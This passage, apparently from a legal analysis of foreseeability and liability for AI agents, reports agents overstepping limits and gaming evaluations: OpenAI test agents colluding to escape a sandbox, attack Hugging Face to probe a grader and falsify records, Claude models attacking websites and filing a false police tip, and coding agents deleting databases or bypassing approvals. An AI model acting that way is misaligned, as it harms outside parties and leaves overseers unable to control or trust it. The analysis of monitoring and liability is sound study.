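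Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these figures. They searched for failures and adjusted the scenarios to particular models, so a low rate may mean only that they had not found a scenario in which that model fails. Gemini 3.1 Pro also generated a remark in 12 of its 20 sabotage runs that the situation might be a test.

Even so, the 2025 blackmail tests did give a warning. They had shown that an agent could put pressure on a person who blocked its goal. Eight months after news of the results, a coding agent published its personal attack on a software maintainer, which Lynch and colleagues describe as an attempt to coerce him into accepting its code. The tests had not shown that an agent would apply pressure by publishing an article about someone.

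### Extrapolating from a small test

A developer may test a model on thousands of requests and then release it to handle billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to estimate the dangers that such a test is too small to reveal.

Their method starts by measuring how likely each request is to cause a failure, instead of recording only whether it caused one. Suppose a developer tests the hospital's scheduling agent on 1,000 simulated waiting lists and runs each list thousands of times. The riskiest list in a typical hundred leads to a dangerous error in 0.1 percent of its runs, and the riskiest of all 1,000 does so in 1 percent. If the developer had run each list only once, it would very probably have seen no errors.

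Written as powers of ten, those two rates are 10⁻³ and 10⁻². The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 3 to 2, while the number of lists has grown tenfold. The method assumes that every further tenfold increase will shrink it by the same proportion, to 1.33 and then 0.89:

| Number of lists | Error rate on the riskiest list | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | Test |
| 1,000 | 1% | Test |
| 10,000 | 4.6% | Forecast |
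| 100,000 | 13% | Forecast |

The real method fits a line through the ten riskiest requests instead of two points. If *p* is the chance that a request causes a failure, the line relates −log(−log *p*) to the logarithm of the number of requests.

Jones and colleagues first applied this to requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the risk of the riskiest request among 10,000 to 90,000. Of these forecasts, 72 percent were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Some misses were far larger, and the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50. About a third of the forecasts underestimated the risk, which is more dangerous than overestimating it.

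They then used multiple-choice questions to test whether a model would seek power, avoid being switched off or copy itself elsewhere. They varied the instructions that assign the model a role, such as health assistant. Their forecasts of the highest chance of a bad answer were off by 5 percentage points on average. The average error was 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no instruction in the test had raised that chance above 50 percent.

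All of this assumes that requests after release are of the same kind as those in the test. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, examined what happens when the test misses a rare and dangerous kind of request. If none of the hospital's simulated lists includes a patient transferred from abroad, whose records use a different format, the line describes only the other patients and may be much too low. When Schwarzer and Niekum applied the method to users' chatbot prompts that had been marked as toxic, it underestimated the highest chance of an offensive reply for all 11 models tested.

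If a model's behavior on common requests reveals little about its behavior on rare ones, a better forecasting formula cannot help. Schwarzer and Niekum suggest instead training the model so that its ordinary near-misses better predict its worst failures. In two simple experiments, this reduced the squared error of the forecasts by factors of 14 and about 60. Developers have not yet shown that the method works for a commercial agent.

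*Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts* raises the related possibility that the pattern Jones and colleagues found reflects the mix of prompts in a dataset more than the model's outputs. If so, a hospital cannot safely rely on a forecast that the developer made with another hospital's lists.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tried to avoid the problem of unrepresentative tests by using real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took conversations that users had had with an earlier ChatGPT model, removed identifying details, and had a new model write the next reply. An automated grader then measured the rate of misbehaviour in the new replies. After the new model was released, the researchers measured the same rate in real use and compared the two. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations.

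For GPT-5.4, the researchers tracked 20 types of misbehavior and fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they had updated the method after the model's release. Across analyses of this and earlier GPT-5 models, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. For types of banned content whose rate changed by at least half, replaying correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, was right in 7 of 13.

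For GPT-5.4, replaying was only about as accurate overall as a forecast that nothing would change since the previous model. Williams and colleagues say this is mainly because many rates were similar for both models and because their method has a fixed bias that mostly affects types whose rates changed little. Replaying was more accurate than the no-change forecast for 8 of the 11 types whose rates had changed by at least half. These larger changes matter most to anyone worried about surprises.

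The largest forecasting error was for what OpenAI calls "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had carried out a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to technical differences between the simulation and the real service. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

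Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that a test can reveal a new form of misbehavior in advance. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and OpenAI did not catch it before release. When the researchers later replayed conversations with that model, an automated audit found it. The result is encouraging, but it covers a single, fairly common behavior that the researchers already knew existed.

Replaying also reduces a problem Anthropic had with Haiku 4.5, which was that the model could recognize tests. When Williams and colleagues asked a model whether conversations were tests, it said yes for nearly all of the traditional tests, but for only about 5 percent each of the real and replayed conversations.

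The evidence is much thinner for agents. The comparisons with real use covered chats and left out OpenAI's coding agent. An agent may make hundreds of calls to outside tools, and letting an unreleased model repeat them on live systems could cause the harm the developer is trying to predict. The researchers therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses. When that model had enough background information, an AI judge could barely tell its imitations from real responses. This does not yet show that forecasts based on the simulation are accurate.

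Williams and colleagues add that a disaster that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million. Old conversations also reveal little about failures that depend on a new ability. Agents' first failures are often either rare events like these or the result of a new ability.

### Judging with knowledge of the outcome

A jury knows what happened, unlike the experts whom Evans and his colleagues surveyed. People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was, an error psychologists call hindsight bias.

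Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested how hindsight bias affects judgments of negligence in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). Some participants decided whether a city should take further precautions to protect a riverside property from flooding, and about three quarters thought a flood too unlikely to justify them. Others considered parallel evidence as if at a trial, after a flood had damaged the property. Most of them found the city negligent for not taking the precautions, and they rated the flood as more probable than the first group did. A third group went through a procedure designed to reduce the bias, but it made no significant difference.

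In the hospital case, jurors would already know that the heart patient had died when they considered whether a careful firm would have paid for a daily check. The reaction to emergent misalignment suggests that knowledge of AI does not protect people from hindsight bias, since many well-informed people called the result obvious within days of learning about it.

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, studied how people in Britain and the United States judge harm involving AI. In their basic story, a user tells an AI system to make money, and it does so by hacking into bank accounts. Participants rated how foreseeable the outcome was for each party from 0 to 100. The average was 68 for the AI system and 38 for the user. All participants knew that the hacking had succeeded, so the study does not measure hindsight bias, but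 it does show that foreseeability ratings can also depend on which party is being rated.

The way the story described the technology influenced the foreseeability ratings. In a later experiment, the researchers split the AI system into a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. The user gave the same innocent instruction as before, but the average foreseeability rating for the user fell from 42 to 18. A defendant's lawyer who explains an agent component by component may therefore make the person who deployed it seem less able to foresee the harm, even though that person's knowledge hasn't changed.

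In another experiment, participants also judged the system's developer. In one version, the developer released the system even though its own tests had shown that the system could attack banks. In the other, the developer had skipped the tests. Participants' ratings of how much the developer caused the harm and how much it was to blame were similar in the two versions, although the user's instructions also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of testing. A jury may have little sympathy for a developer that avoids testing so that it can plead ignorance.

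In the version where the developer ignored its tests, the user had explicitly ordered the hack. Participants still thought the developer was better able to foresee the outcome than the user. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people may have been thinking of attacks on banks in general rather than this one. If jurors do the same, they may apply, without being told to, the rule that only the kind of harm must be foreseeable.

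Courts can reduce the influence of hindsight by relying on evidence from before the accident, such as published test results, the developer's recorded forecasts and the deployer's risk assessment. They could also borrow the design of the survey on emergent misalignment. For example, in a case about a hospital scheduling agent, an expert who has not heard about the accident could read a list of ten possible failures, including the real one, and say which ones a careful hospital should have prepared for. This expert's answer would be more informative than the opinion of one who already knows what went wrong, although suitable experts would be hard to find if the accident was widely reported.

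### Which predictions a court could rely on

By 2026, researchers had documented agents that coerced people, sabotaged work, altered records and hid what they had done, so a deployer could not credibly call these kinds of misbehavior unimaginable. But researchers who search hard for failures will find many that never occur in practice, so after almost any accident an injured person can find a paper that seems to predict it. A court should give more weight to a warning about a similar agent with similar access, but should treat even that as better evidence that the harm was possible than that it was likely.

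Forecasts of how often a behaviour will occur are accurate enough to be useful for chatbots but are largely untested for agents. Suppose a firm relied on OpenAI's forecast of 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, each case costs a customer $1,000, and a filter that prevents every case costs $5,000 per 100,000 replies. The expected loss is $1,700, so going without the filter seems reasonable. At the actual rate, the loss is $35,200 and the filter is clearly worth buying. If the firm had known that about one forecast in twenty was too low by a factor of 21 and the rest were roughly right, it should have expected a loss of about $3,400. Going without the $5,000 filter would still have been reasonable, but a $3,000 filter would have been worth buying.

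The exact form of a new failure has been the hardest thing to predict. Experts did not foresee the form of emergent misalignment, and an audit found calculator hacking only after it had occurred. Excusing deployers whenever nobody predicted the form of their agent's failure would therefore excuse nearly every new failure.

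## The 2026 agent incidents and California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together to break into Hugging Face. In its technical report, OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of agents attacking anyone without authorization. The novelty of the failure is not enough to excuse OpenAI, because its staff had seen signs of trouble several times in the weeks before. California is suing the company partly for that reason.

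### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells to the public. The other was a research model that it had trained to be persistent and work with other agents, and never planned to release. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent gets a piece of software with a specified flaw and must try to break in by exploiting it. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone, without internet access. It had switched off some of the safeguards in its public products because they would have hidden what the models could do.

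The fullest account of the agents' behavior is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, conducted the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research. They found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, about 1,200 of which exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board in less than a week. About 700 took part in the attack, and nearly all of those were copies of the research model.

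The trouble began when agents assigned impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, according to OpenAI, and 93 percent of the tasks that came up on the message board were among those 198. The agents soon worked out how to produce correct answers, but they assumed that an automatic grader would also check how they had obtained them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, and that they recognized the attack was outside their assigned tasks. The grader did not check how answers were obtained, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone.

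The break-in lasted from July 11 to July 13. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) says six days, which would be right if the count began on July 8, when the message board started. The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of internal data and copied four private collections of code.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and announced it on July 16. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to odd activity inside its own systems. The next day, nine days after the break-in began, its investigators realised that its agents had probably carried out the attack. California's account differs slightly, alleging that OpenAI learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. In both accounts, OpenAI did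 not know about the attack while it was happening.

METR's findings are good evidence of what the agents did, although its investigators had only six days on site and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read the records. The findings are much less useful for deciding whether OpenAI was careless, because OpenAI and METR agreed to leave out how effective OpenAI's safeguards were and whether the attack was part of a broader pattern. The best evidence on those points is OpenAI's own report. The company had an interest in how that report read, so its admissions are more credible than its explanations.

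### Warnings before the attack

Only what OpenAI knew, or should have known, before the break-in can count as notice. The table combines OpenAI's report with four incidents that the New York Times uncovered and Hensley (2026) summarised in *OpenAI’s AI Tried to Breach 4 Other Targets*.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| May 8–13 | Agents in training tried to get around the block on internet access and began leaving notes for one another. | Apparently nothing |
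| About May 26 | Agents reached the internet without permission. Others used exposed login details to create a page on Hugging Face. | A team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access. |
| May 25–June 21 | Agents doing ordinary research tried to get into four outside data systems and succeeded once, in Australia. | Unclear. OpenAI told Australia about three months later. |
| June 26–27 | Agents took control of an internal OpenAI service. | Staff traced an alert to ExploitGym and let the test continue. |
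| July 4–5 | Agents overloaded the same service. | Staff discovered the takeover and shut the service down. |

OpenAI blocked the routes it had found and restarted its hacking tests on July 7. A day later, agents got onto the internet again through a different flaw that nobody had known about.

OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. It also says that the importance of the message board was "not apparent to leaders" in charge of incident response. That is a weak defence, because the staff who responded on June 27 had already identified the message board, and the law generally treats what employees learn in the course of their work as known to their company.

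California relies on a much larger number, alleging in its complaint that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It's hard to tell from the complaint's introduction how much notice these incidents gave, because it doesn't date them. Radar Digital's *California sues OpenAI over safety failures in AI agent tests* (2026) reports that, according to the state, only 27 of them were public when it sued. Losing control of an agent also doesn't necessarily mean that the agent successfully attacked anyone.

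Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, describes two incidents that OpenAI rated "critical" but did not discover or disclose for months. An incident in May that OpenAI found in September gave it no actual warning in July, but it could still count against OpenAI if a careful company would have been checking its records in May.

The public accounts therefore don't show how many of the 80 came before the attack, but they do show that OpenAI's staff saw a warning three times, in late May, on June 27 and on July 5. The last two warnings involved the same test that led to the attack, so they are better evidence that OpenAI had notice than the undated total of 80.

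### What California claims

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, in an environment with exploitable flaws and without proper oversight. The state also alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public about how securely it ran its tests.

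OpenAI's own report confirms that the company ran the tests with reduced safeguards, that its staff saw warnings, and that its controls failed. California's other claims remain allegations, including the claims that OpenAI put growth ahead of safety, deceived its users and obstructed the state's investigation.

OpenAI replied that other laboratories have the same problem. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, also pointed to the company's published findings and stronger safeguards, and said it had dealt constructively with the attorney general's office, Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages.

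California is suing OpenAI under the state's Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, and foreseeability matters differently in each. The complaint does not allege negligence.

California's unfair competition law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A company can break it without intent or carelessness. To prove deception, the state must show that the company's statements were likely to mislead members of the public. If OpenAI falsely told its users that it tested dangerous models in secure, closely monitored environments, the state could win on that point even if nobody could have foreseen the attack. Foreseeability would matter more to the penalty, because judges consider how willful the misconduct was when setting it.

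The penalty is up to $2,500 for each violation, so the total depends on what a court counts as a violation. If it counted 80 losses of control, the maximum would be $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it counted a misleading statement once for each of a million users, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices and to change how it operates.

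A **public nuisance** is a substantial and unreasonable interference with something the public is entitled to, such as health, safety or the free use of property, and it must affect a considerable number of people. If the defendant did not intend the interference, the state usually has to show that the defendant was careless or reckless, or that its activity was abnormally dangerous. Whether the defendant was careless depends partly on what a reasonable company would have foreseen. The state's case can be easier if the defendant knew of the hazard. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeal court upheld liability against paint makers that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing the hazard. That may be why California stresses that OpenAI acted "knowingly".

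The nuisance claim has a weakness unrelated to foreseeability. California has to show a danger to the public at large, but the agents broke into one company. The state argues that anyone who relies on a computer or an internet connection could be at risk from the next escape.

Incidents after July help the state here, even though they gave OpenAI no notice before the attack, because a court deciding whether to order changes has to consider whether the danger continues. Huamani and Burke (2026), in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, report that the research laboratory Transluce found agents, apparently from OpenAI, attempting a crude and unsuccessful hack of a US Department of Education website. If such attempts are still happening, they support an order even if no one could have predicted the first one.

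### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's point about other laboratories has some support. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had recently documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies.

Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and found that four of its models had reached the open internet during tests. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but had connected it by mistake. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs, and Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package. The same outside partner had built the tests in all four cases.

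These failures are easier to judge than OpenAI's. Wrongly connecting a computer to a network is an old and common mistake, and a company can check for it without predicting what its agent will do. Anthropic could argue that it relied on its partner to set up the tests, but it chose to run models that could hack, with their usual safeguards turned off. An independent check of the connection would have taken very little effort.

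In October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes less dramatic incidents. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies, during tests and everyday work inside the company. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

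In one of these incidents, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam. According to Fortune's report that month, Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

Hardly anyone would have predicted a false murder tip, but anyone who gives an agent live access to websites with forms can expect it to submit something it shouldn't. A false statement to the police is one of the more serious possibilities. Taking two months to find out what the agents had done is a separate failing, because a company can't use an incident to prevent another until it knows about the first.

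Anthropic has since built a system that monitors for unexpected internet access and attempts to escape a test. When it finds either, the system blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

The two companies' records suggest that OpenAI was not uniquely careless, but that is only a limited defence, and the incidents were not equivalent. Anthropic reported no case in which a model broke out of its test environment and compromised an outside system, whereas OpenAI had found its agents in control of an internal service days before the attack.

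### Applying the three views to July

If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence and a court found that OpenAI owed it a duty, the three views would reach the same conclusion on the most likely version of the facts, but for different reasons.

On the view that excuses unforeseeable failures, OpenAI would have to show that no earlier evidence suggested an attack like this. OpenAI's best evidence is how much the details surprised people who study such systems. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, lists five surprises in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). Cotra had expected a few separate escapes, not 700 agents working together, and had assumed that the agents wanted the answers to their tasks. Cotra also did not expect them to risk failing their own tasks to help other agents, or to try so hard to falsify records of what they had done.

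This is better evidence than most, because Cotra wrote down mistaken expectations instead of claiming to have seen the attack coming. Cotra was surprised by the attack's scale and how it happened, but knew before the investigation began that agents had escaped and broken into Hugging Face. These surprises therefore don't show that an escape was hard to foresee.

OpenAI's position on July 7 was like that of a driver who feels faint, pulls over, takes some medicine and sets off again. It had stopped using the compromised service and fixed the flaw, which was more than the groggy bus driver in *Kaiser* did. But the warnings had also shown that OpenAI's agents looked for flaws and used them, and fixing that flaw did not change this behavior, so the excuse probably fails even on this view.

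On the kind-of-harm view, the attack was foreseeable even without the warnings. OpenAI was testing whether its models could break into computers, and it used a sealed environment to keep them from reaching outside systems. An agent breaking into an outsider's computers is the kind of harm that such an environment exists to prevent. A security practitioner quoted in eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI AI Models Breach Hugging Face During Security Test* also said that security teams had spent a year warning that a capable agent would find a way out that nobody had designed. The practitioner said this after the attack, so hindsight may have influenced the comment.

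Hugging Face would still have to prove that OpenAI should have done something differently. OpenAI could reply that it needed to switch off safeguards to measure what its models could do, and that such tests protect the public. That is a good reason to remove filters that make a model refuse to hack, but a poor one for omitting a monitor that steps in when an agent leaves the test, since the monitor would not have affected the result. OpenAI already had a system that reviews agents' risky actions before they happen. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that this system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

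OpenAI could also have paused the test on June 27 until its staff understood what the agents were doing. The delay might have mattered for a model that OpenAI was about to release, but the company was never going to release the research model that led the attack.

On the third view, none of this matters much, because OpenAI should pay even if it did everything right. It chose to run agents that could hack, and a break-in is characteristic of that activity, just as damage by a drunken sailor was characteristic of running a ship.

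The views separate when the facts change:

| Version of events | Excuse for unforeseeable failures | Foreseeable kind of harm | Liability without foreseeability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings from May to July, as in OpenAI's account | Probably liable | Probably liable | Liable |
| Careless containment, but no earlier warnings | Possibly excused | Probably liable | Liable |
| No earlier warnings and every reasonable precaution | Not liable | Not liable | Liable |

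In the second version, OpenAI could argue that no group of agents had ever done this. A court that required the particular failure to be foreseeable might accept that argument, while a court that asked only about the kind of harm would not. This version is hypothetical for OpenAI, but it may be close to the truth for another company whose agents escape for the first time. The third version shows what strict liability adds, although existing American rules would make it hard to impose on OpenAI for a break-in that caused no physical injury.

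A court's ruling on OpenAI would not easily apply to most deployers. OpenAI trained the models, ran the test and kept records of the agents' reasoning. After the attack, it reviewed its training records and found that one training run had rewarded agents for probing systems outside their tasks, and that they had done so more and more as the run went on. OpenAI could have reviewed those records earlier, whereas a hospital that buys a scheduling agent has no such records.

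The hospital would also be using a different product. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software in its public products cut the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. The July attack is therefore weak evidence that an ordinary customer's agent will attack outside systems. The false tip in Philadelphia is more relevant to such a customer because it required only an agent with access to a live website.

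## What deployers can know about the agents they run

Like the hospital, PocketOS had no training records to review before a coding agent deleted its database in April 2026. But unlike the model's developer, PocketOS could see which systems the agent could reach and what customers would lose if those systems failed.

IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, summarises the views of more than 20 members of Singapore's legal community, some of whom work for OpenAI, Google or Meta. According to the paper, the model's developer chooses the training data and runs the safety tests, but does not control how customers use the model. The deployer decides what the agent may read, change or delete, and who supervises it, but cannot repair a flaw in the agent's design. Often a third company builds the agent on the developer's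 model, as Cursor did for the agent that PocketOS used.

Suppose a coding agent deletes a company's live database. Several facts made that possible, and different parties could have known them:

| Fact | Who could have known it beforehand |
|---|---|
| The model tends to work around obstacles instead of stopping. | The developer, from training and tests. The deployer, if its own logs showed it or somebody told it. |
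| Agents have deleted other customers' data. | The developer and the product's maker, from complaints. The deployer, once a case is public. |
| The product lets the agent delete things without asking. | The product's maker. The deployer, by trying it on a copy. |
| The agent's login works on the live database. | The deployer. |
| The agent can also delete the backups. | The deployer, though it may have to ask its hosting company. |
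| Customers cannot work without the data. | The deployer. |

The last three facts are enough to justify a separate backup, and the deployer can learn all of them without knowing anything about the model. The deployer therefore can't excuse itself by saying it never saw the training data.

The hospital's scheduling agent is a harder case. Suppose it makes a particular dangerous error once in 100,000 lists, and 1,000 hospitals each use it for one list a day. A single hospital would expect to see the error once in 274 years, but the developer's customers together would see it about every 100 days. The developer could spot the pattern within a year if the hospitals notice the errors and report them.

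The model's developer and the deployer may both miss a fault that appears only when the parts are combined. IMDA points out that an agent's memory, tools and outside systems can interact in ways the developer never tested. The deployer is usually the first to have all the parts together, so it is mainly the deployer's job to do a trial run before the agent can affect anything important.

### Constructive knowledge and the duty to inquire

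A deployer can't avoid liability just by not finding things out. The law treats people as knowing whatever a reasonable person in their position would have known or discovered, which is called constructive knowledge. Under the negligence statute of New South Wales, for example, a risk is foreseeable if the defendant knew or ought to have known of it.

Sometimes a deployer already knows something that should lead it to investigate. If an engineer sees an agent change files it was told to leave alone, a careful firm finds out what else the agent might change. When the work is dangerous enough, the firm should investigate before anything odd happens. A hospital that lets an agent rank surgical patients should ask the developer about known errors, look for published incidents and test the agent on past patient lists. A shop that uses the same model to draft advertisements needs to do much less.

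Constructive knowledge covers only what a reasonable inquiry would have revealed. If the developer knew of no relevant fault, the hospital's failure to contact it would have made no difference. The family would then need to show that some other sensible step, such as a test, would have exposed the danger.

*Law at the Speed of AI* applies the same idea to company directors, who must take reasonable steps to inform themselves and make sure serious risks are reported to them. It argues that staff in most organisations now use agents without permission, often without the directors' knowledge, but that directors ought still to know about harm from this use.

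It cites *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), in which Delaware's highest court let a shareholder sue the directors of an ice-cream maker whose board had no system for monitoring food safety. The case is a useful precedent against a board that never asks whether its staff use agents. But directors generally owe their duty of oversight to the company, so a breach does not by itself give an injured outsider a claim. A board could also know that its staff use agents without knowing that a particular agent is likely to delete a database.

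### When one failure becomes notice to everyone

In July 2025 a coding agent deleted the production database of a user of Replit, a platform for building software with AI. Agents deleted PocketOS's database nine months later and a television show's edit six months after that. Each victim could say that this had never happened to it before, but each time that was weaker evidence that the loss was unforeseeable.

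How soon a deployer can be expected to know about a published failure depends on its line of work. PocketOS, a software company using a coding tool, could reasonably be expected to have heard about the Replit case within nine months. A television producer is less likely to follow such news, but whoever connected an agent to its production server should have checked what could go wrong. The deployer also needs time to respond. Withdrawing an agent's permission to delete takes minutes, so a few weeks would normally be ample, whereas replacing a hospital's scheduling system could take a year.

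The earlier incident must be similar enough to suggest a precaution. The Replit deletion was a warning to anyone whose agent could delete important data, but it gave hospitals almost no reason to think that an agent might misjudge which patient was sickest.

Two papers from 2026 seem to disagree about how much deployers should already know. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* emphasises that users cannot always foresee what an agent will decide. But it also states that a person who tells an agent to send an email can expect it to write and send the text, and might be responsible if the text is defamatory. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that published incidents have already put deployers on notice, and that an agent's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk and so cannot be an excuse.

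The two papers disagree less than they appear to. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* is mainly about individual users and particular decisions, whereas *Law at the Speed of AI* is about organisations and kinds of harm. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* also predicts that the dangers will become better known, and its latest sources date from March 2026, before the PocketOS deletion and the attack on Hugging Face. *Law at the Speed of AI* discusses California's suit.

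*Law at the Speed of AI* has the better argument about a company that connects an agent to a live database, but *The AI Criminal Mastermind* is more convincing about a private person whose shopping assistant hacks a website. *Law at the Speed of AI* also proposes a system for registering and controlling agents, and the case for that system is stronger if deployers are already on notice.

Some members of the Singapore group went further and suggested that everyone who builds or uses agents has foreseen and accepted their unpredictability. Others replied that foreseeability would remain a problem unless someone identified the type of harm. The reply is right, because a deployer who knows only that an agent might do anything cannot tell which precaution to take.

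Deployers can also know something about how agents respond to setbacks. Gervais and Nay ran 50 trials in which an agent faced a series of problems while working on a task. None of the agents drifted from its goal, even when it gave up trying to reach it. Under severe constraints, some switched programming languages or wrote their own cryptographic code without anyone suggesting it.

The Singapore group heard of a similar case at a real company. An agent needed the head of engineering to approve its bug fix, but he was off work in another time zone. The agent found a way to release the fix without him. A deployer that knows of such results can expect a blocked agent to look for a workaround, even though the deployer cannot predict which one. The deployer should therefore test whether its approval rule still works when an agent tries to get around it.

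### Updates, system cards and missing reports

A deployer's knowledge of its agent can go out of date even if the deployer changes nothing. Many agents run on a model that the developer hosts and can replace. If the developer announces a new version and lets customers keep the old one for a while, a hospital that switches without testing is responsible for its own carelessness. If the developer changes the model without telling anyone, the hospital may keep relying on the old model's good record, and only the developer could have warned it.

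The hospital could still look for changes. Suppose it runs the agent every morning on 50 varied practice lists whose right answers it knows. If an update makes the agent fail on 5 percent of such lists, the hospital has a 92 percent chance of noticing on the first day. If the update makes it fail on one list in 1,000, the chance is only 5 percent. So it is reasonable to expect a hospital to catch a common new fault quickly, but not a rare one.

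*When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) advises companies to keep evidence of how an agent was configured when it acted. A hospital that doesn't know which version of the model it was running will find it hard to blame a failure on an update.

A system card is a developer's description of a model's tests and known weaknesses. IMDA suggests that developers should disclose gaps in how well a model follows instructions, how often it asks a person for confirmation, and whether it exploits flaws in the way its work is scored. Knowing how often a model asks for confirmation would be particularly useful to a company choosing a coding agent. If a card shows that the model seldom asks before deleting files, the company has a specific reason to block deletions itself.

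Such a warning helps the developer show that it took care, and makes it harder for the deployer to claim surprise. How much harder depends on the deployer. A hospital group can pay somebody to read a technical document, but a shopkeeper using an assistant to order stock probably won't know the document exists. System cards can also leave out important results. Anthropic, for example, declined to publish its full blackmail tests for Haiku 4.5. And system cards describe the model, which may behave differently once another company adds its own instructions and tools.

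Deployers cannot learn from incidents that developers do not disclose. According to California, most of OpenAI's losses of control were still not public when the state sued. An incident does not put a deployer on notice if no reasonable inquiry would have uncovered it. The developer's own position gets worse, because it knew or should have known of a danger that its customers did not know about.

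If each of the 1,000 hospitals corrects its own agent's mistakes without telling the others, even with no intent to hide them, any hospital where an accident happens later can truthfully say that it had heard of no similar case. A shared system for reporting incidents would prevent some of those accidents and make it easier for a court to decide what a hospital should have known on a given date.

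### Contract terms that shift the risk

A developer's terms may assign the customer responsibility for everything an agent does. Such a term can decide which company finally pays, but not which one was careless. Solicitors Journal notes that contracts are also less useful to injured outsiders, who are not parties to them. The heart patient's family never agreed to the developer's terms, so those terms would not normally stop the family from suing the developer for negligence.

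Terms that warn of "unexpected actions" also give the deployer some notice, but not much, because the same words could describe anything from a misspelt name to a deleted hospital archive. The Singapore group worried that each company in the chain would pass the risk to the next until it reached the end user, who is often the least able to understand it. Singapore and some other jurisdictions have laws that limit such disclaimers.

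A contract can also make up for what a deployer doesn't know. IMDA gives the example of a company whose agent buys goods all week but whose staff review the purchases only weekly. The company could negotiate a right to cancel any purchase within a week, which protects it from mistakes it hasn't imagined. A large hospital group could insist on advance notice of model updates and prompt reports of other customers' incidents. A small clinic usually has to accept standard terms, and a court should take that into account when deciding what the clinic could have found out.

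### What Article 26 will require

The European Union's AI Act will make some of this inquiry compulsory for deployers of "high-risk" systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, which reproduces the text, these deployers must:

- use the system according to its instructions and monitor how it works;
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority;
- make sure that any input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative;
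- suspend the system if they have reason to think it may present a risk even when used as instructed, and promptly tell its provider or distributor and the authorities;
- report a serious incident immediately, first to the provider and then to the importer or distributor and the authorities;
- keep automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise.

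None of these duties applies yet. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 26*, they will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. An amending regulation that entered into force on July 27, 2026 postponed the duties. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards.

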